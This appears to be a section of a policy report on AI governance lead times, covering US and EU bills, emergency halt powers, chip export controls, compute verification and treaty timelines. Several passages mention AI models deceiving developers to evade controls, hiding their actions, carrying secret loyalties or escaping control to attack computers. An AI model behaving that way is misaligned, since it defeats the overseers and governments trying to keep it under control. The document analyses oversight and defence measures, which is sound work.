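California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, and legislators introduced a milder one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in January 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) discusses the choices California still faces in implementing the law a year after it passed.

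Concern rose quickly in Washington after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026, as Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a broad draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in early June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls those seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject. But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

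There are now three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and also relies on independent organisations.
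- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on December 2, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

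Voluntary agreements are quicker. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House on outside audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord has no legal force (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

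| Measure | Starting point | In effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | About 6.6 and 7.3 years |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 2.7 years |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | First test results, May 2024 | 13 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
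| Most of the SAFE AI Act | Draft, December 2026 | 18 months after it passes | Over 18 months |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Signing, September 2026 | Due 31 December 2026 | 3 months |

Every measure in the table except the SAFE AI Act was adopted, so including the many bills that failed would make the typical wait longer. The table also shows a drawback of speed, because the two quickest ways to get outsiders into AI companies, the accord and the British institute, both depended on the companies' consent.

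### Preparing for a short transition

Suppose full automation comes at the end of 2027 and superintelligence six months later. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, which would be extraordinarily fast, most of its measures would take effect in July 2028, just after the transition ended. If it passed the act in June, they would take effect in December 2028. A body like the British institute could be ready in time if a government began now. Once the transition had started, even setting up such a body would take too long, and officials would have to use the powers, staff and procedures they already had.

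An emergency power is useful only if someone sees the danger in time. The danger may come from a model that a company uses only for its own research, since the software feedback loop can run without any public release. A rule that requires approval before release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, might not cover such a model. Evaluators who work inside the company would have a better chance of noticing the danger. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is over 40% of a six-month transition, so evaluators need continuous access.

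If the SAFE AI Act's evaluators are among the measures delayed for 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt during that time but would have little independent information about when to do so. The auditors due under the White House accord could provide some of that information if companies let them report urgent findings to the government.

Incident reporting is another source of warning, but only if the law covers the right incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft of the Great American AI Act with state laws. Under the draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, which would have allowed earlier warnings. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which state laws include. Those may be the most important incidents for someone worried about AI takeover,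 and they may do no visible harm at first.

Companies also have to be able to carry out an order. Representative Ted Lieu is sponsoring a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials and companies could rehearse such an order now to find out who has to approve it and which hospitals or banks would lose a service they rely on. They could also agree that certain observations, such as a tripling of a company's pace of progress or proof that a model has hidden its actions, will trigger a prepared response. Otherwise they might spend much of a six-month transition arguing about whether the evidence was strong enough.

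Congress can pass a law within weeks of a shock. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and many of its provisions came from older proposals that had not passed. A well-drafted AI bill that fails in 2027 could likewise provide text for a law passed after a later shock. But legislators in a hurry tend to adopt whatever text is available, and the emergency powers they grant can last for decades.

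Emergency powers can also make a coup easier. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to attempt one, and a president who can switch off every rival's AI is closer to having exclusive access to the technology. A power to stop a model is safer than a power to take it over, and safer still if it lapses after a few weeks unless a court or Congress renews it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that companies check their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Governments can make the second change through their own contracts, without waiting for a new regulator.

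### Finishing what has begun in a medium transition

A three-year transition starting at the end of 2027 would last until the end of 2030. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, its main measures would be in force for the last two of those years. A new law that took as long as the EU's would not apply until 2033. In a medium transition, governments can therefore finish measures already under way, but they have little time to start over if those turn out badly.

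A shortage of staff would then probably cause more delay than legal text. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), discussing a similar plan for US regulation, notes that a requirement to test each new model has force only if the government's AI centre has the people and tools to keep pace with every release. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for that centre from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

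The $100 million is small compared with what the companies spend. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the whole $100 million would buy AI for fewer than 170 evaluators and leave nothing for their salaries. Evaluators with much less AI than the researchers they oversee could quickly fall behind, so a regulator may need a right to use the companies' own models and chips.

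People also disagree about who should do the testing. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same methods as the AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that they would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. The case for government testing is stronger in a short or medium transition, because a competitive market for testing takes time to develop. Private testers have more to offer in a long transition, when there may be many more developers to check.

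### What a long transition rewards

Some of the most valuable work takes so long that it makes sense only if the transition is long or starts late. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives as examples founding a research field, training students, completing a doctorate and rising through a government department. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from first plan to real effect. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which Ord had not heard of. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

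If full automation comes at the end of 2027, a book begun now could have its effect before the transition ends, as long as the transition lasts more than about four years. A field that grew as slowly as AI governance would need a transition of about nine years to mature. But a field can be useful before it matures, and a government may hire its first graduates in an emergency.

Political careers are slower still. Forethought notes that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more when they have time to move on to more influential posts. Training current officials helps sooner. An official who learns in 2027 how evaluators test a model can use that knowledge the same year and will know whom to call if a test goes wrong.

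Safety research in China also needs a long time to develop. Forethought thinks China's attitude is more likely to matter if advanced AI comes late. A long transition would make this more likely still, because Chinese developers would have time to catch up even if American ones started ahead. Safety researchers in China could then be the people best placed to persuade a leading developer to be careful, and foreigners can't create a research community there in the middle of a crisis. "Preparing compute controls and international agreements" covers what formal agreements between states require.

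### Whether early rules will fit

The usual objection to legislating now is that nobody knows what the technology will look like. The EU's experience supports this objection, since its original proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, and a chatbot with many uses did not fit those categories. A poor law may also make a better one harder to pass. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated among legislators could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing it could use up the political will for stronger rules.

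Legislators can avoid much of this problem by granting adaptable powers first and leaving the details until later. The law would settle who may inspect a model, demand information or order a halt, and a regulator would write and revise the technical standards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would even let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI improves, a power discussed in "Deciding whether to lengthen the transition". The EU's law already grants a smaller adaptable power. It places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can change that amount without new legislation.

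*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Government agencies would publish the levels within six months and set the safeguards required at each. Examiners stationed inside the companies would check the safeguards, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. Six months is ambitious for a subject experts disagree about, but agencies could correct a rough scale more easily than Congress could amend a statute.

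A regulator given adaptable powers may never turn them into working rules. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes the plan it reviewed for this reason, since the plan stated developers' liability for severe harm as a single principle and left others to devise a workable standard. Courts can also narrow a vague power. American judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, so Congress would have to state plainly that the regulator may inspect unreleased models or stop a training run.

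The harm from a wrong guess depends on the kind of rule. A right to enter a company, read its incident reports and question its staff stays useful when developers change how they build AI, but a required test can become useless. Evaluators can also start work before the standards are finished. The SAFE AI Act could therefore bring its provisions on evaluators and incident reporting into force at the same time as the emergency power, and keep the 18-month delay for the rules that need it.

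## Preparing compute controls and international agreements

U.S. regulators can stop American companies from developing AI, but not Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A government that wants more time needs some influence over developers abroad, and most proposals for gaining it start with controlling chips.

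### Why chips can be governed

Governments can control chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. Chips are physical goods, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips used outside China, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments can therefore control most of the world's supply.

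Frontier AI also takes a lot of chips. The Nvidia H100 is a widely used AI chip that serves as a unit of computing power. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $3 billion. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need up to 70 megawatts before cooling.

Sites of that size are hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to measure one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They concluded that the site has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, and they could see where builders had cleared villages to make room for it.

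Sixteen H100s, by contrast, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Compute governance depends on dangerous AI needing thousands of chips, and it works less well as that number falls.

### The tools and their lead times

Export controls, which restrict who may buy AI chips or the machines that make them, can change within days. On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the American controls, announced a rule aimed at companies that get around them by renting chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule applies to data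 centres that provide such customers with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips.

But this rule on rented chips came four years after the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. Controls are also easy to reverse. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. And new controls leave a country with the chips it already has.

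Reporting thresholds require developers to tell the government about training runs above a set size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and gave companies 90 days to file their first reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Laws usually last longer than executive orders, but they take longer to pass. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Under all of these rules, regulators have to trust developers to report honestly unless someone can check the chips.

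A location check can show whether a chip has left the country where its owner is supposed to keep it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Texas unless someone extracts its key. Chips that already hold a suitable key might need only a software update, which could take months. Scher and colleagues warn that these methods are at an early stage and that owners could refuse the update.

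Hardware limits can go further. A chip could be designed so that it can't join a cluster above a certain size, or so that it stops working without a new licence every few weeks. Its designers would have to protect it against owners who can take it apart. Designing and testing such a chip would probably take at least two years, and more time would pass before chips with the limit supplied most of the compute in use. If a developer's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa projects until 2029, older chips will provide only 15% of it two years after every new chip has the limit. But those older chips will still exist, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

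Inspectors can monitor older chips by entering data centres, counting the chips and checking what they are doing. Inspections can start quickly once countries agree to them. The United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, a month after signing a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, and its inspectors entered Soviet sites on 1 July. However, finding out what a chip is computing is harder than counting missiles. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

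The lead times in the table for location checks and hardware limits are rough estimates.

| Tool | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Days to three months for a rule, years to affect the total stock of chips | Rented chips and domestic production |
| Reporting thresholds | Three months by executive order, one to three years or more by law | Developers can lie |
| Location checks | Months for chips with a suitable key, years for others | Owners can refuse them |
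| Hardware limits | At least four years | Older chips keep working |
| Inspections | About six months after an agreement | Undeclared sites |

### How a compute limit loosens

A limit on training compute restricts how many operations a developer may use, but developers can achieve more with the same number of operations as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, after t years the limit allows AI that would have needed g^t times the limit at the start. Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, taken from historical trends in algorithms. The table applies this rate to their draft agreement's limits of 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster.

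| Years | Limits are looser by a factor of | Training limit as strict as 10^24 FLOP was | H100s that can do what 16 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At this rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the 10^24 FLOP limit around April 2026.

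Progress also sometimes jumps ahead of the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Published estimates of g also differ widely. If g is 10 rather than 3, a limit becomes 1,000 times looser after three years instead of 27 times.

A regulator can lower the limit every year, but not indefinitely. After about two and a half years at the lower rate of algorithmic progress, a single H100 can do what 16 did at the start. Eventually the regulator would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips.

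### China's chip industry

Export controls also weaken as China makes more of its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. In September, Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips, and it plans to link far more of them into single systems. Somala and Bye still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. Even if Huawei's output doubled every year relative to Nvidia's, closing a 25-fold gap would take more than four and a half years.

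The gap between the largest data centres is smaller but still wide. Cottier and Bye estimate that the site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the November rule, which could reduce the figure considerably if the United States enforces it.

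A large lead in chips doesn't bring an equally large lead in AI. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), making up a 25-fold shortage of compute would take nearly three years, yet Scher and colleagues put China about six months behind. Rented and imported chips explain part of the difference, and Chinese developers can also learn from published research. Chip production is a poor guide to how many chips each country's best developer uses for its leading model.

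Export controls are most useful in a short transition that starts soon. China could not build many new chip factories in six months, and the United States could cut off China's access to rented chips within days. In a ten-year transition, China would have time to build its own supply, and the controls would give its government a strong reason to do so.

### Why fast software progress strains compute limits

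The table above assumes that efficiency improves at its historical rate. After full automation, the software feedback loop could make it improve much faster. In the earlier example where the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and r is 1.5, ten doublings take about four months. If training efficiency improves at the same rate, a fixed compute limit becomes about a thousand times looser in that time. If efficiency tripled each year, the same change would take more than six years. Even in a short transition, then, a regulator that reviewed its limits once a year would hold its first review too late.

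A limit on training runs also doesn't cover AI systems that are doing research. Once a company has trained an AI that can replace its researchers, it can run millions of copies without starting another large training run. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before anyone trains such an AI. If the halt comes later, inspectors would also have to control what people use existing models for, which would be much more intrusive.

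Limiting how many chips a developer may use for AI research would work better at that point. In the simplest version of the model, research speed is proportional to the number of chips, so removing 90% of them makes each doubling take ten times as long. The four months become more than three and a half years. But officials could do this in time only if they already knew where the chips were and had people on site to confirm that they were switched off.

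### How long treaties have taken

Even inspections that can start within six months need an agreement first. The table shows how long eight treaties took to go from the first formal talks to entry into force.

| Treaty | First talks | Signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arms) | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1.7 years |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 years |
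| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 years |
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | August 1995 | Adopted December 1997 | February 2005 | 9.5 years |
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear arms) | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12.4 years |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Spring 1974 | July 1974 | December 1990 | Over 16 years |
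| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |

The two quickest treaties built on earlier ones. The negotiators of New START could draw on 15 years of inspections under START I. The Montreal Protocol added limits to a general convention on the ozone layer, and the whole process took seven years from the first talks on that convention in 1982. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also added urgency, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes.

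Fear also helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962. They still disagreed about inspections for underground tests, so in July 1963 they left those tests out of the treaty and agreed on the text in ten days.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest parallel to a limit on training compute. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the numerical limit in their draft. Negotiators agreed on the cap within months, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough and did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and new verification rules followed in 1990. If they had done this in the 1970s, the treaty might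 have taken effect much sooner.

Suppose serious talks on AI began now and full automation came at the end of 2027. At the pace of New START, an agreement would enter into force in August 2028, too late for a six-month transition. A three-year transition would leave four years in all, enough to match the pace of the two quickest treaties. A ten-year transition would leave enough time to match five of the eight. These figures are probably optimistic, because they exclude agreements that never took effect. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it is still not in force.

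### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty to prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build, which they think could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because relatively little extra training can make a capable model much more capable.

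Any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to be at a monitored site. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Small research groups could keep working without permission, but a secret training run above the main limit would be very slow unless someone linked several hidden clusters.

To verify compliance, governments would first locate the chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, data on power use and tips from whistleblowers. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to agree in writing before any run that needed approval could start. They would see the training code and data, and check that the run used only methods on an approved list. Governments would also interview researchers to find out whether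 anyone was working on banned algorithms. Scher and colleagues consider these interviews feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. A technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The limits could then be adjusted fast enough to respond to a sudden gain in efficiency, as long as neither government blocked the extension. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear sites.

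Countries could adopt the agreement in stages, starting by building trust and sharing information, then moving towards the full agreement as political support grew. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on which methods worked. Countries would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology.

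Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have large drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. The draft also has little political support so far. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence, but they don't claim that any government is ready to negotiate one.

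They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it when it was written. Efficiency has improved in the year since, and at the rate of improvement they use, the limits would now have to be about a third as high to be equally strict.

### US–China talks and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China are far from any such agreement. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They had held the first of these talks by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

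At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, but reports that experts see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

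The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The American rule on rented chips took effect the same week.

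None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still be very useful in a short transition, when either government might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

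- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

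The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its declarations need no ratification, so a compact could be ready by the end of 2027. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and the four aims include no limits on compute. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If full automation comes at the end of 2027, that order could leave Britain with neither a binding agreement nor a law during a short transition. Britain could avoid this by drafting the law while the talks continue.

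### What to prepare for short and long transitions

In a short transition, governments would have to rely on promises they could make and check within weeks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did this in November 1958, when they stopped nuclear tests without a treaty. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A promise to switch off the largest data centres would be easier to check than a promise to stop training, because satellites can detect whether a site gives off heat but not what its chips are computing. Switching off the data centres would also be much more expensive, since the same chips serve hospitals, banks and ordinary users.

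Officials should draft a short emergency agreement as well as a full treaty. The emergency agreement could specify which sites would stop, how each side would check them, and how long the halt would last without a new decision. Officials can write it now, without the other country's approval, and test it in exercises.

Contact channels also take time to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis began, and it was working ten weeks later. The new AI channel could be ready sooner, but it needs a list of incidents that each side will report and officials on call to answer. One obvious incident to list would be an AI escaping its developer's control and attacking computers in both countries.

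Verification tools need to be tested in real data centres. The United States and China could each open a small one to engineers from the other country, who would try to detect a training run disguised as ordinary use. The United States and the Soviet Union took about nine months to carry out their joint experiment in verifying nuclear tests after agreeing to it in December 1987, so a similar AI trial that started in early 2027 might be finished before the end of the year. Even a failed trial would help, because it would show negotiators which promises not to rely on. The United States can also start recording where every new AI chip goes without waiting for China, which would make the chips easier to find later under any agreement the two countries reached.

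An inspection regime like the one in the draft needs a long transition, unless countries start work many years before a short one. They would have to find millions of chips, train inspectors, agree on what the inspectors may see, and persuade other states to join. Chips with built-in limits would then gradually reduce the need for on-site inspectors. A medium transition might be enough for an agreement between the United States and China on their largest data centres, if they had already tested the tools. The section "Deciding whether to lengthen the transition" discusses whether governments should use such controls to delay superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project proposes in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

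### Cheating, abuse of power and lost benefits

Critics of an agreement expect countries to cheat. The usual reply is that a secret project would need thousands of chips and skilled people, and that somebody would notice. At half its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a year, so finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 6,400 of them. They would cost about $200 million and draw 4.5 megawatts, which is little enough power to hide in an ordinary industrial building, so governments would have to rely more on sales records and whistleblowers than on satellites. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years about 240 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. The reply is fairly strong today, but it gets weaker each year unless restrictions on research prevent these efficiency gains.

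A country could also leave the agreement openly and use the chips it still had. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke out might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. Other countries would respond to a breakout with sanctions and, if necessary, other means of disrupting the project. The agreement would therefore depend on governments being willing to risk a serious conflict to enforce it.

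Governments might also abuse their power to track chips, monitor training and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom because, if it obeyed anyone, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They also suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared control between countries. Shared control may be the best of these protections, because a president who wanted to train a secretly loyal AI would need approval from a rival country's inspectors. But it would do little to protect citizens from being questioned or punished by their own government under the agreement, and it would give two governments a veto over research everywhere.

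The agreement would also delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth that depend on more capable general systems. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, so many of the benefits of today's AI would remain. The loss grows with every year of the halt, which makes the agreement much harder to justify if the danger turns out to be small or if a few years of safety work would have been enough. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. World leaders could end the halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough, but they could not undo the release of a superintelligence that had escaped control.

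## Weighing short transitions against long ones

A foundation that spends its whole budget on training safety researchers in China has nothing left for rehearsing an emergency halt, which would be far more useful in a six-month transition. To choose between the two, it needs to know how likely short and long transitions are and how much leverage it would have in each. Leverage is the good that a unit of effort does if a given case comes about. Effort should go where probability times leverage is highest. If a grant would do twelve times as much good in a case with a 10% chance as in one with an 80% chance, it is better to prepare for the unlikely case, because 0.1 × 12 is more than 0.8 × 1.

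Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

### Cotton-Barratt's model of direct work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared two problems: making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (S, for "soon"), and making it safe if it arrives in 20 to 70 years (L, for "later").

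The value of one more unit of work on the soon problem, v(S), is p(S) × m(S), where p(S) is the probability of facing that problem and m(S) is the chance that the extra unit turns failure into success. The same formula applies to L.

To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt assumes that people have very little idea how hard either problem is, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of r, the total work that everyone does before the solution has to be ready. The slope of a logarithm is 1/r, so one more unit adds half as much if others are doing twice the work. To allow for near-sightedness, he also multiplies each unit by n, its relevance compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived. This makes m proportional to n/r, and the comparison becomes:

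v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio is inverted because extra work by other people makes each unit of work less valuable. The full model has one more term, for the spread in the estimates of each problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt leaves it out of the simple version because it is usually small. Even if the estimates for one problem spanned six orders of magnitude and those for the other only three, this term would change the answer by at most a factor of two.

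Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford supplied estimates of the three ratios.

| Ratio | Meaning | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | How likely soon is, compared with later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | How relevant today's work is to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | How much more work the later problem will get | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

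Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work was worth about three times as much on the soon problem, even though the researchers thought that problem was less than a quarter as likely to arise.

The result depends heavily on the last ratio. With the lowest estimate, 1.4, it falls to 0.46 and favours the later problem, and with the highest it rises to 9.9. As Cotton-Barratt warns, the result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of r rather than with r, the same medians would give about 1.0, and the two problems would deserve equal priority.

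### When work attracts more work

The direct-work model treats the amount of future work as fixed. But a research project can also train people, raise questions for others to pursue and persuade funders that the field is worth supporting. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a growth model at the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline, driven by the work already done. Raising the total so far by 1% makes it 1% higher at every later date.

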